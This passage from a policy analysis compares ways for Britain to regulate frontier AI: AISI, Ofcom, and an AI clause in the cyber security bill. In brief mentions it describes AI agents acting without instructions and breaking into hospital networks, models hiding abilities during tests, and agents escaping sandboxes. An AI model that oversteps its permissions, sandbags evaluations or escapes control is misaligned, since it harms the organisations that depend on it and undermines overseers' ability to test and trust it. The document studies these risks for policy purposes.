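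AISI could supply the technical knowledge that Ofcom lacks, and Ofcom says the two already work closely to exchange knowledge. A closer partnership would again raise the concern that companies will be less candid with AISI. Ritchie is optimistic, noting that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to Ofcom and the competition regulator. But Ofcom currently has no power over the companies' frontier research, and they might be more cautious if that changed.

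Ofcom would also bring its existing disputes into frontier safety. Meta is challenging how Ofcom calculates fees and fines, 4chan has sued it in an American court, and Yan reports that American politicians including Vice President JD Vance criticised the Act's age checks. Many of these disputes involve free speech, which ministers deliberately kept out of AISI's work in 2025. The White House could more easily present a safety test as censorship if the regulator requiring it also regulated social media.

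Parliament could try to prevent neglect by creating a frontier division inside Ofcom, with its own statutory duty and a separate fee on developers. Financial regulation offers a mixed precedent. Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority supervised both the safety of banks and their treatment of customers. After the financial crisis, Parliament split those jobs between two regulators, partly so that each could concentrate on one. A protected division would give frontier risks more attention than Ofcom's existing teams would. But giving it separate duties, money and specialist staff would be most of what it takes to create a new regulator.

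## Giving the powers to ministers through cyber security law

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an AI clause for a cyber security bill already before the House of Lords, which was quicker than empowering AISI or Ofcom. The clause could let the state inspect the developer of a model like Kestrel and make it run tests, but ministers would have to make regulations first. The law would cover the developer only as a supplier to an essential service, such as electricity or health care. This makes the clause much narrower than a frontier AI law, although its critics think it is too broad.

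### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which make certain organisations protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The regulations already cover operators in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure, and providers of online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing, according to the law firm Travers Smith's guide, *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The bill would add large data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and would let regulators extend the rules to critical suppliers. It would cap fines for serious breaches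 at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Ministers would gain powers to make further regulations and to give directions for national security.

The bill was not originally about AI. In a debate on 14 July 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, the government called the existing regulations "a targeted security intervention" and said "we regulate only where we must". MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill by then, and ministers tabled the AI clause while the bill was in the Lords. The Prime Minister's Office was still calling the legislation a bill on 30 November. Both Houses must agree on the same text before it can become law.

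### How a developer could come under the clause

On 12 October, a week before the clause appeared, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". The minister gave three examples: reporting near misses, reducing risks that AI could spread across several organisations, and learning from AI incidents. Ben Spencer had proposed the reporting of near misses in February, so ministers were moving towards an opposition idea on that point.

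Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, and would let politicians impose sanctions on companies that refused. Smith is a critic writing an opinion piece, but the two accounts are compatible, because a government that wants to know why an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers may need to test the model.

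Smith writes that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model and its developer could both fall under the bill as a critical supplier. That is possible, but merely supplying the model would not be enough. Under the bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a critical supplier only if four conditions were met:

- The company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the rules cover.
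- It relies on network and information systems to supply them.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service that the customer provides.
- The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life in at least part of the UK.

If an electricity company used Kestrel to draft letters to customers, a failure would be a nuisance, and Kestrel's developer would hardly count as critical. The regulator would have a much better case for treating the developer as critical if the company used Kestrel to balance supply and demand on the network or to defend its control room against hackers. The developer's size would not matter much. The minister told the Commons committee examining the bill that these provisions could bring in smaller providers too (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)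 Debate* (2026)).

The word "directly" could cause difficulty. If the electricity company bought its software from a start-up that had built it on Kestrel, the direct supplier would be the start-up, not Kestrel's developer. A regulator might still reach the developer through a cloud provider, because cloud providers are covered and the developer may supply them directly. Smith thinks the law could also reach the developer of an open-weight model. That seems more doubtful, since a developer that publishes its weights may have no dealings with the company that downloads them.

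The model most dangerous to a hospital may be one that the hospital has never bought, so a law that chooses companies by whom they supply could miss its developer. If criminals used Kestrel to attack a hospital that used a rival's product, Kestrel's developer would not be that hospital's supplier. The developer might come under the law because of another customer, but its duties would then depend on who had bought the model, not on how well it could break into networks. A developer that kept a dangerous model for its own research would supply it to nobody, so that model would not bring the developer under the law.

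### What ministers would decide later

The clause leaves most of the detail to regulations. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation will follow, with an industry consultation. Ministers will have to settle what counts as an AI incident, which tests they can demand, whether a developer must provide a version of its model with the safeguards off, and how much of the company an inspector can examine. Those decisions would determine whether the clause gave Britain anything like the access that AISI now negotiates.

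The regulations will also have to cover sanctions, and ministers could copy the bill's two scales of fine. The ordinary maximum is 4% of turnover, but a company that disobeyed a national security direction could be fined up to 10%, the same share as under the Online Safety Act. These directions would let the secretary of state tell a regulated organisation to act against a threat to its systems that put national security at risk. If AISI found that Kestrel could take over the hospital networks it was supposed to defend, a minister could probably direct hospitals to stop using it, but Kestrel's developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

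That would fall well short of a general power to halt a model. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who also introduced ControlAI's draft bill on superintelligence, proposed an amendment that came closer when the cyber security bill was in the Commons. Under the text given in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations could have given the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre used or deployed, in a security or operational emergency. The power would have been most useful for models running in Britain, since a minister could have done little more about a model running in California than cut off its British copies.

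In November, a month after the clause appeared, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new legislation would work together. The request was fair because ministers now had two unused or unfinished powers relating to frontier models, section 216A and the AI clause, and had not explained how they would fit together.

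The AI clause and section 216A tend to suit different cases. The AI clause suits cyber-attacks and agents that act without instructions, which are the cases that fit section 216A worst. Section 216A could cover a chatbot that taught a terrorist to make a pathogen, but cyber security law would be poorly suited to this case because such a chatbot would not normally threaten the security of a hospital's computers. Even together, the two powers would leave out most of what a developer does with a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

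### Ofcom's second path

The existing rules divide enforcement among about a dozen regulators, some of which are ministers. Each supervises its own sector, and the bill would keep this arrangement. The regulators most likely to deal with a frontier developer are these:

| Service | Regulator | How a frontier developer might be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas supply in Great Britain | Ofgem and the energy secretary, jointly | Its model helps to run or defend the network |
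| Hospitals in England | The health secretary | Its model manages appointments or records |
| Internet infrastructure, such as domain name services | Ofcom | Its model defends the systems that direct traffic |
| Data centres (under the bill) | Ofcom and a secretary of state, jointly | It runs a large data centre, or supplies a model to one |
| Search engines, cloud services and managed IT | The Information Commission, successor to the Information Commissioner's Office | It runs such a service, or supplies a model to one |

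Ofcom would therefore gain a role in frontier AI separate from the Online Safety Act. It already enforces the 2018 regulations for internet exchange points, domain name services and the registries that manage internet addresses. The bill as introduced would add data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs them only for its own use. Any British site large enough to train a frontier model would be far above both thresholds. The science secretary was to share the job with Ofcom, but since July's reorganisation another minister will have to take the science secretary's place.

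As a data centre regulator, Ofcom could ask whether an intruder could get in, whether the site could survive a power failure, and how quickly the operator would report an attack. This might help protect a model's weights from theft, a risk that section 216A does not cover. Ofcom could not use these duties to ask whether the model was safe to release, because it would be regulating the building and its computer systems much as it would if they held bank records.

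The supplier provisions might extend Ofcom's powers slightly. If data centre operators came to depend on Kestrel to manage their networks, Ofcom could consider designating Kestrel's developer as a critical supplier. If ministers then gave the sector regulators the testing powers in the AI clause, Ofcom could in principle demand tests of a frontier model. Both steps are uncertain. Ofcom would also have this role only for digital infrastructure and data centres, while Ofgem or the health secretary might ask the same developer different questions about the same model.

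Some peers proposed a new clause, listed in the UK Parliament amendment papers, that would have moved the sector regulators' functions to a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The office would have had to keep expertise in each sector and cooperate with the National Cyber Security Centre. A frontier developer would find one regulator easier to deal with than several. But the office would have regulated cyber security, and it would have needed AISI or a similar body to understand the models.

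Baroness Kidron tried a more direct approach with an amendment, recorded by UK Parliament, that would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the rules cover. It was a probing amendment, which a member tables to make the government explain a bill, and she wanted to know whether the definition already included language models and AI agents. If ministers had accepted the wording, a developer like Kestrel's would have had duties in its own right, without anyone having to show that an electricity company depended on it. Another of her amendments, in a later UK Parliament paper, would have let Ofcom bring smaller data centres under the rules.

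### No statutory role for AISI

The government's October plans give AISI no powers. In the 12 October statement, Narayan promised to discuss changes to the bill with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry out the measures. AISI's staff would presumably be among the experts, but only as advisers.

Peers proposed amendments that would have given AISI new powers. The second part of Kidron's amendment on digital services would have given AISI and the Information Commission a say in whether small companies kept their exemption from the rules. Lord Clement-Jones's amendments, published in the UK Parliament papers, went much further and would have let AISI set standards, inspect and enforce. They would have made AISI a regulator through a cyber security bill, with the risks to its relations with developers that the Tony Blair Institute had described two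 years earlier.

AISI could still do much of the inspection work. The 2018 regulations let a regulator appoint someone else to carry out an inspection, and neither Ofgem nor the health secretary has staff who can test a frontier model. If ministers kept that arrangement for AI, a regulator could appoint testers from AISI and make the final decision itself. That would be close to the compromise in which AISI has a right of access and another body enforces the law, and it would raise the same doubts about whether developers would be candid.

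On the same day as the statement, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the Industrial Revolution in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The minister said early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. Parliament therefore created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan cited this history to argue for expert institutions, and praised AISI as one. But the comparison better supports the case for a regulator, because the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent and penalise those who broke the law, and AISI has neither power.

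### The government's reasons

Ministers acted in October mainly because AI agents had begun to behave in ways nobody had asked for. Narayan told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. The Cabinet Office added that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. If an agent is moving through several hospitals' computers, officials cannot wait for a developer to decide whether to share its logs.

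The choice of bill also had practical advantages, though ministers did not state them explicitly. A new AI bill would have had to start from the beginning, and Labour had already omitted such a bill from two King's Speeches. The cyber bill was well advanced, had regulators and penalties in place, and its aim of keeping hospitals and power stations working was uncontroversial. A foreign government would find it harder to object to Britain protecting its electricity supply than to Britain requiring a licence for American models.

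The drawback is that the bill's purpose limits what ministers can do with it. They can justify testing a model because the grid depends on it, but would struggle to justify testing one because it might manipulate voters or because its developer was using it to build a more powerful successor.

### Objections to the clause

Smith's complaint about scrutiny is the hardest to answer. The government tabled the clause at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial amendments, and Smith expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it in either House. MPs had gone through the rest of the bill line by line in February, but they could consider the AI clause only when the bill came back from the Lords, and such debates are usually short.

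Parliament had also received the government's main explanations of the bill's delegated powers before the clause existed. UK Parliament's list of bill papers dates the memorandum for the Lords to 19 June and a supplement to 25 August. The Lords committee that checks such powers had objected to a much smaller power, which would let ministers change what the government's reports on the regime had to cover, and Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove that power. A power over the testing of AI models deserved at least as much attention.

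Ministers can reply that they will consult before making regulations, and that tests written into an Act would soon be out of date. AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, became too easy for the best models almost at once. This is a good reason to leave the choice of test to regulations, but a weaker reason to leave open who can inspect a company, for what purpose and with what right of appeal, because these don't have to change when a new model appears.

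Smith's objection that the clause is too broad is only partly right. Smith claims that any use of a model by an energy company could bring the model's developer within the clause's scope, which goes too far if the four conditions for critical suppliers apply. Smith also writes that the state would be able to regulate AI for the first time since it became widely available, which overlooks Ofcom's case against Itai. But if a company were designated because of one product, inspectors could want to see much more of its work. The regulations would need to limit inspections to the systems that the essential service relied on, or include a reason for not doing so.

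Other parts of the bill besides the AI clause also cover foreign companies. Travers Smith notes that the bill applies to firms that provide services in the UK wherever they are established, which is unavoidable when so many British organisations use American cloud providers. Ministers could have trouble inspecting an office in San Francisco, and would find it as hard as Ofcom does to collect fines abroad. But cyber security law lets them put pressure on a foreign company's British customers, which Ofcom cannot do in its dispute with 4chan. A developer that refused a test might lose its contracts with every hospital and electricity company in the country.

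Using that leverage could hurt Britain too. Smith argues that the country depends on American and Chinese models, and points to a flaw found that week with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. If developers delayed their models in Britain to avoid inspection, British defenders would get the best tools later than attackers elsewhere. The government's own figures support this concern. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments' software. Ministers were extending the programme while seeking powers over the companies that supply it.

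### Burnham's announcements of 30 November

Six weeks after the government tabled the clause, Burnham had an opportunity to propose further powers of compulsion. AISI had warned in a letter the previous day that AI capabilities could outrun human control. The prime minister responded with a Cabinet committee on AI, work by AISI on international standards, and an appeal to developers to be open about their risks and accept AISI's help with testing, none of which gave anyone a new power over a company.

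The Cabinet committee may matter most for the choice of enforcer. It can settle disagreements between the three departments that have shared responsibility for AI since July, and decide which minister would take charge of a law. It could also decide against having a law. The government could already discuss the subject in the AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs.

Voluntary standards could later become compulsory. Narayan said in October that AISI would take "a significant role" in shaping a common understanding of technical standards, and promised an initial list of areas for progress that afternoon. A standard for testing whether an agent can escape from its sandbox would bind nobody at first. But ministers could refer to it in regulations under the cyber bill, and a developer that supplied an essential service would then have to meet it. AISI would have written the standard but would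 not enforce it. This route would also suit Burnham's plan for an international agreement, because a company is more likely to accept a test that several countries recognise.

Burnham, however, asked companies to cooperate even after the White House had shown in September how easily that cooperation could stop. In October the Cabinet Office had quoted Narayan telling developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but no law would have let Narayan stop a company that released the system anyway.

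Together, the measures suggest that the government will keep relying on voluntary agreements for most frontier development and reserve compulsory powers for companies that supply essential services. Reynolds's rejection of compulsory testing before release fits this reading. The AI clause would not necessarily require such testing, because a company normally becomes a supplier after its model is on sale. Ministers seem willing to investigate a model that hospitals already depend on, but they have not yet shown that they would make a developer wait for test results before selling a model.

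## What would decide between the options

Reynolds's case against a frontier AI law depends on a prediction that developers would keep their models out of Britain, while supporters of a law predict that they would not. The rival plans also make assumptions about whether Ofcom could learn to test models, whether AISI could learn to enforce a law, and how much harm ministers could do by interfering. There is some evidence on all these questions, and ministers could get more at fairly low cost.

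### Would legal powers cost Britain its early access to models?

A law could harm British customers' access to frontier models on sale without harming AISI's access to models before they go on sale, or the reverse. Reynolds warned of losing frontier models in general, but officials reportedly worry more about AISI losing its early access to American ones.

The best evidence on models for sale comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares when each model became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, and gives the most likely reason for any delay, judged from public sources. About 7% of the releases reached the UK late or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU.

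Smith uses the 7% figure to argue that regulation is already delaying British access to frontier models, but 7% is only about 26 releases in eight years, and it covers every release, however capable the model. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests. The EU waited once, when Anthropic took 71 days to bring the web version of Claude 3 Opus to Europe, though European developers could use the model through Anthropic's developer interface from the start.

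GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. Most of those 56 involved data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*, highlighted the same finding. The rules that have kept models out of Britain were therefore mostly about privacy, so the study cannot show directly how developers would react to a safety law.

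Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, developers care about how predictable a regulator is as well as what the law requires. A British law with a published test and a fixed deadline should then cause fewer delays than a vague duty that takes years to interpret.

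Meta held back about 15% of its releases from Britain and 26% from the EU, the highest rates of the four companies. The EU is a far larger market than Britain, so a large market does not guarantee quick compliance with its rules. But delays became less common over time. GovAI suggests this may be because AI companies now have proper compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere.

Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate before a law passes. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Ministers should probably give little weight to such threats unless the company making them has carried one out before.

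The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a test of what Reynolds fears. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release by May 2026. That is only mildly reassuring, because the European Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, but early compliance was patchy. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Irish research group AIAL, found that many of the published summaries were vague. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but did not say which version. Companies might therefore keep selling their models in Britain but do as little as possible to comply, which is a different problem from the one Reynolds describes.

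The American government gets access to unreleased models without a statutory right to it. AI Central, a newsletter, reported in 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing agency, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased frontier systems. No Act establishes the agency either. In June a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

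This is weaker support for the British government's preference for voluntary testing than it might seem, because the American agency, unlike AISI, has the threat of export controls behind its requests. GovAI notes that these controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos.

Britain has some leverage over foreign developers because the leading ones have customers and offices there. The most drastic sanction, keeping a model off the British market, would also hurt the businesses and hospitals that wanted to use it. AISI's expertise gives developers another reason to cooperate. A company that stopped cooperating would lose AISI's free testing, although it could hire private testers.

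The government also depends on the companies. In October it announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic are to support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The gift is useful, but a frontier AI law would regulate both companies, and they could later withhold the credits.

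AISI's early access is a harder problem because the most serious threat to it so far came from the US government. A legal right of access might not have prevented the interruption in September. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, so a British duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have applied. If the company had wanted to sell the model in Britain, it would have had to choose between British law and a request from its own government, and would probably have delayed the British launch.

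GovAI found no case in the first five months of 2026 of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in Britain or the EU. It thought American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to access than European regulation. Britain could therefore lose access to some models whether or not it passes a law.

On this evidence, a modest duty to let AISI test models before their British release would be unlikely to keep many products out of Britain. It would add little work for companies that already submit their models voluntarily. A power to hold back releases for weeks might have a larger effect, but GovAI's figures provide almost no evidence about that. The officials' worry about AISI's early access is more plausible than Reynolds's broader warning, because the White House has already interfered with that access once.

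The EU will provide better evidence over the next year or two. Researchers could repeat GovAI's study on releases since August 2026 and check whether delays have risen more in Europe than in Britain. This would take time, because GovAI's data contain an average of only 47 releases a year. At the old rate, three or four of those would reach Britain late, and an increase to six or seven might be chance. Researchers should also check separately whether developers give the Commission unreleased models, since a company could launch every product in Europe on time and still refuse to share models before release.

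Ministers could also learn from their own cyber security bill. When they consult on regulations under its AI clause, developers will have to decide how to respond to compulsory testing by the British state. If developers accept it for models that hospitals and electricity companies rely on, the argument that they would abandon Britain over a wider law becomes weaker. If they stop supplying those customers, Reynolds will have a much better case. It would help to ask the White House in advance how it would respond to compulsory testing, since its answer may matter more than the companies'.

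### Could either body do the other's work?

AISI and Ofcom report technical teams of similar size, but the teams do very different work. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. In June 2025, Ofcom counted more than 100 technology experts, about 60 of them working on AI.

Ofcom's experts work for a regulator that covers radio spectrum, telecoms and broadcasting as well as online safety. WiredGov's *Ofcom’s Strategic Approach to AI, 2025/26* lists some of their projects, including a laboratory for online safety technology, research on using machine learning to predict how radio signals travel, and a tool that finds patterns in consultation responses.

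Job advertisements show the difference. Ofcom's *Senior AI/ML Technology Advisor* describes a post advising policy, supervision and enforcement teams on the AI behind online services, assessing whether proposed interventions are technically feasible, and explaining complex ideas to senior staff. An advertisement for a research post at the AI Security Institute lists knowledge of how developers design, train and evaluate frontier models, along with skill in choosing research problems and writing code efficiently.

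Ofcom's adviser could tell an investigator whether X was able to block a certain kind of image, while AISI's researcher could find out whether a model was hiding an ability during a test. Some people could do both jobs, but an organisation that has hired for one cannot assume its staff can do the other. Ofcom already relies on AISI for this kind of knowledge. Ofcom's 2026 AI strategy cites AISI's finding that models could complete only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, but in 2025 could complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience.

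Ofcom has built up a technology team for online safety since it took on that work in 2023, but it is hard to tell how quickly its technical staff has grown because no published figures seem to count the same kinds of staff each year. A Freedom of Information request in June 2026 asked for three years of figures on data scientists and analysts. Ofcom's reply, *Staff in data science and data analytics roles* (2026), gives a single number, 27, and none for earlier years. That is less than half of Ofcom's count of people working on AI, so the totals depend heavily on who counts as an expert.

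AISI needed special permission to hire its specialists. The civil service normally hires through open competition, which can take months, but top AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, describes the solution it agreed with AISI in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission approved certain types of role in advance, and AISI could then fill a small number of them without open competition, provided it gave candidates several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on how it used the permission, and the commission later let it make more appointments this way.

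AISI says it can also recruit people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. These arrangements suit a research institute that competes for staff with companies in San Francisco, but they suit enforcement less well because the exceptions to open competition are meant for fixed periods. If AISI had been running a case as long as Ofcom's investigation of X, the person who tested the model might have left before an appeal tribunal needed their evidence.

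AISI has some freedom over pay. The research post falls outside the civil service's pay framework for digital jobs because it needs rare expertise. AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a 2026 advertisement, offered between £100,000 and £162,500 for one of the institute's most senior posts. A good researcher at a leading developer can earn far more. Ofcom withheld individual salaries when it answered the freedom of information request, so a precise comparison is difficult. Its staff are not civil servants, so it does not need the commission's permission for an unusual appointment. Ofcom could try to hire AISI's researchers, but they might not want to work for a regulator whose main business is broadband, broadcasting and social media.

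More money is on its way to AISI. The £500 million that Burnham cited on 30 November was for several purposes, and HM Treasury had listed the main security items in October:

| Budget item | Amount | Is it for AISI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, for testing new systems and developing technical standards | £120 million | Yes |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for the new laboratory | £165 million | No |
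| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million | No |
| National Cyber Shield, to improve cyber defences with AI agents | £60 million | No |

These items add up to £415 million. The Prime Minister's Office said the £500 million would also protect schools, hospitals and councils, which may account for the rest. But it did not mention biology, so the two announcements may not cover exactly the same spending. Either way, AISI's share is about a quarter of the headline figure.

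The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million was for. If it covers three, it will add £40 million a year to a budget that AISI put at £66 million in mid-2026, an increase of about 60%. AISI could hire many more testers with that. The announcement did not mention lawyers or investigators, or any new money for Ofcom.

AISI lacks experience of using legal powers against a company that resists. In the year to March 2026, Ofcom opened online safety investigations into nearly 100 services and imposed 18 fines, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). Ofcom's *Section 400 Accounts 2025-2026* records penalties of £47.2 million across all the industries it regulates, including a £21 million fine for Royal Mail over late deliveries. Ofcom therefore has staff who know how to gather evidence for a case, answer a company's objections and defend the result in court.

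If AISI became the regulator, it would need a written procedure telling developers how it would reach a decision and when they could reply. The people who ran the tests should probably not make the decision, because they may find it hard to judge criticism of their own work. Developers would also need somewhere to appeal. Parliament could provide most of this in an Act, and AISI can already get advice from government lawyers, but AISI would need several contested cases to learn to use the procedure well.

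The Zero Energy test shows that a result can be useful for research but open to challenge when used for enforcement. AISI disclosed the configuration mistake that had helped OpenAI's models. This was good research practice, and the test remained informative. If AISI had used the same result to delay GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's lawyers would have based their appeal on that mistake. AISI might have had to rerun the test before it could act, while the company lost sales.

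Even so, I think it would be easier to teach AISI to enforce than to teach Ofcom to evaluate frontier models. Britain has plenty of regulatory lawyers and many regulators whose procedures AISI could copy, whereas few people anywhere have tested the newest models. This favours ControlAI's original plan, but enforcement duties could make AISI's testers slower and developers less candid. Ofcom would not run that risk just by hiring more people.

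Neither body would have to do everything itself. Ofcom could take advice from AISI, as it already does, or commission private testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a British industry that employs about 12,500 people to check AI systems and includes firms such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They suggest that the national accreditation service could certify firms that meet requirements AISI has helped to write. Most of those people probably do not work on frontier models, but even a few firms that did would make an enforcer less dependent on AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, as a regulator would if it sent them every difficult question.

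The government could test these claims without waiting for a law. It could choose an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ask AISI, Ofcom and a private firm to judge separately whether it crossed an agreed threshold. AISI would then write up its result as a provisional decision, and outside lawyers would challenge it on behalf of an imaginary developer. This would show how much of AISI's work would survive a challenge, and whether Ofcom's experts could assess someone else's test, which may be all an enforcer needs. The exercise would take a few months and cost far less than a new regulator.

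### How much should independence from ministers count?

Suppose AISI finds that Kestrel can take over hospital networks, and the law allows somebody to delay its release. The developer has just promised to build a large data centre in the north of England, and the White House has told Burnham that it wants the launch to go ahead. Whether Kestrel is released on schedule might depend on who has the power to delay it.

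| | Ofcom | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An Act that only Parliament can repeal | None of its own |
| Who would take the decision | Ofcom, under its own powers | A minister, or officials acting for one |
| Can a prime minister move it or change its job? | Only partly, without an Act | Yes, by announcement |

Under current law, Ofcom could continue with a case even if a worried minister called about it. If it gave in to the minister, someone could challenge its decision in court for taking irrelevant factors into account. Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair in June 2026, wrote in the annual report that the board keeps decisions "free from party-political or commercial influence". Ofcom also describes itself as accountable "to Parliament and through the courts", and tribunals regularly examine its decisions.

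Statutory independence protects a regulator's particular decisions better than it protects its general attitude. In January 2025 the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, another independent regulator, left after ministers decided that it was not doing enough for economic growth. They replaced him temporarily with a former head of Amazon's British business. Ministers did not decide any of the authority's cases, but its staff must have understood that ministers wanted it to do more for growth. Ofcom also has a legal duty to consider economic growth, and ministers choose its chair as well.

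AISI has much less protection, since it describes itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government". The prime minister moved it to another department in a week, without a vote in Parliament, which shows how easily a prime minister can reorganise it. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of AISI's old department a mistake because three departments with wider responsibilities would now have to coordinate, though it was not writing about AISI's independence.

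AISI has also become part of Burnham's diplomacy. The Prime Minister's Office announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that Burnham was offering AISI's expertise to other countries. Burnham also asked AISI to publish its letter about the risks of AI, and de Zoete and Burnikell's warning appeared on the government's website as a publication of the prime minister's office. This is all normal for civil servants, but if AISI recommended blocking an American model, it could upset the negotiations it was helping the prime minister conduct. Its directors could feel some pressure to soften a report even if nobody ordered them to.

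A minister who decided Kestrel's case personally would have an even clearer conflict of interest. The Investment Security Unit, which handles takeovers, is the obvious model for enforcement by a minister. In July the government moved that unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department, according to the Cabinet Office. A similar unit for AI might therefore report to Reynolds, who opposes compulsory testing and whose department tries to attract technology companies to Britain.

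Independence from ministers is different from openness to Parliament, and AISI has no legal guarantee of either. The Commons committee that later listed the ten gaps, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to complain that AISI had only that week confirmed the committee's July request for a meeting. AISI gave evidence in October, so the delay did no lasting harm. Ofcom appeared before 18 select committees and all-party groups in its last reporting year, though it is a much bigger organisation with more work to account for.

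There is still a serious case for leaving the decision with ministers. Blocking Kestrel could damage Britain's trade or its intelligence relationship with the United States, and a regulator has neither the information nor the authority to weigh those harms. A minister can, and voters can remove the government if they dislike the result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants the government to decide which risks society should accept.

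The loss of access in September supports this view. The White House put pressure on American companies and did not need to influence AISI, so a more independent AISI could not have prevented the loss either. It would still have needed ministers to negotiate the access back, and they might have tried less hard for a body that had recently embarrassed them.

Independence could also make the law weaker in practice. Burnham has spoken more urgently about AI than most regulators do, while Ofcom is openly reluctant to intervene. If a prime minister wanted to stop Kestrel, an independent Ofcom might consider the evidence insufficient. People who want independence because they expect ministers to be too soft on developers might not want it under a government stricter than the regulator.

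Monetary policy offers a possible compromise. The Treasury sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England decides the interest rate needed to meet it. The Treasury can override the Bank in extreme economic circumstances, but it has to put the order before Parliament, and no government appears to have used this power. A frontier AI law could work similarly. Ministers would set the thresholds, an independent body would decide whether Kestrel had crossed one, and a minister who wanted the launch to go ahead anyway would have to give Parliament reasons. Some of those reasons would be secret, so a small group of MPs might have to hear them in private.

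This would not stop a determined minister from overruling the regulator, but the minister would have to do it publicly. It would work only if the thresholds were reasonably precise. A threshold such as "able to take over a well-defended network without human help" leaves room for argument about what counts as well defended, but "a danger to national security" would leave nearly everything to the judgement of whoever applied it.

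Evidence can settle only part of this disagreement, because people differ about how much power elected politicians should have over technical decisions. But it would help to know how often pressure already affects AISI's work. A parliamentary committee could ask, in private if necessary, which findings AISI had wanted to publish and could not, and whether a minister, a developer or an allied government had objected. If there were almost none, AISI's place inside government would look less worrying. If ministers had regularly delayed or softened its reports when AISI could only advise, they would probably interfere more once it could stop a product.
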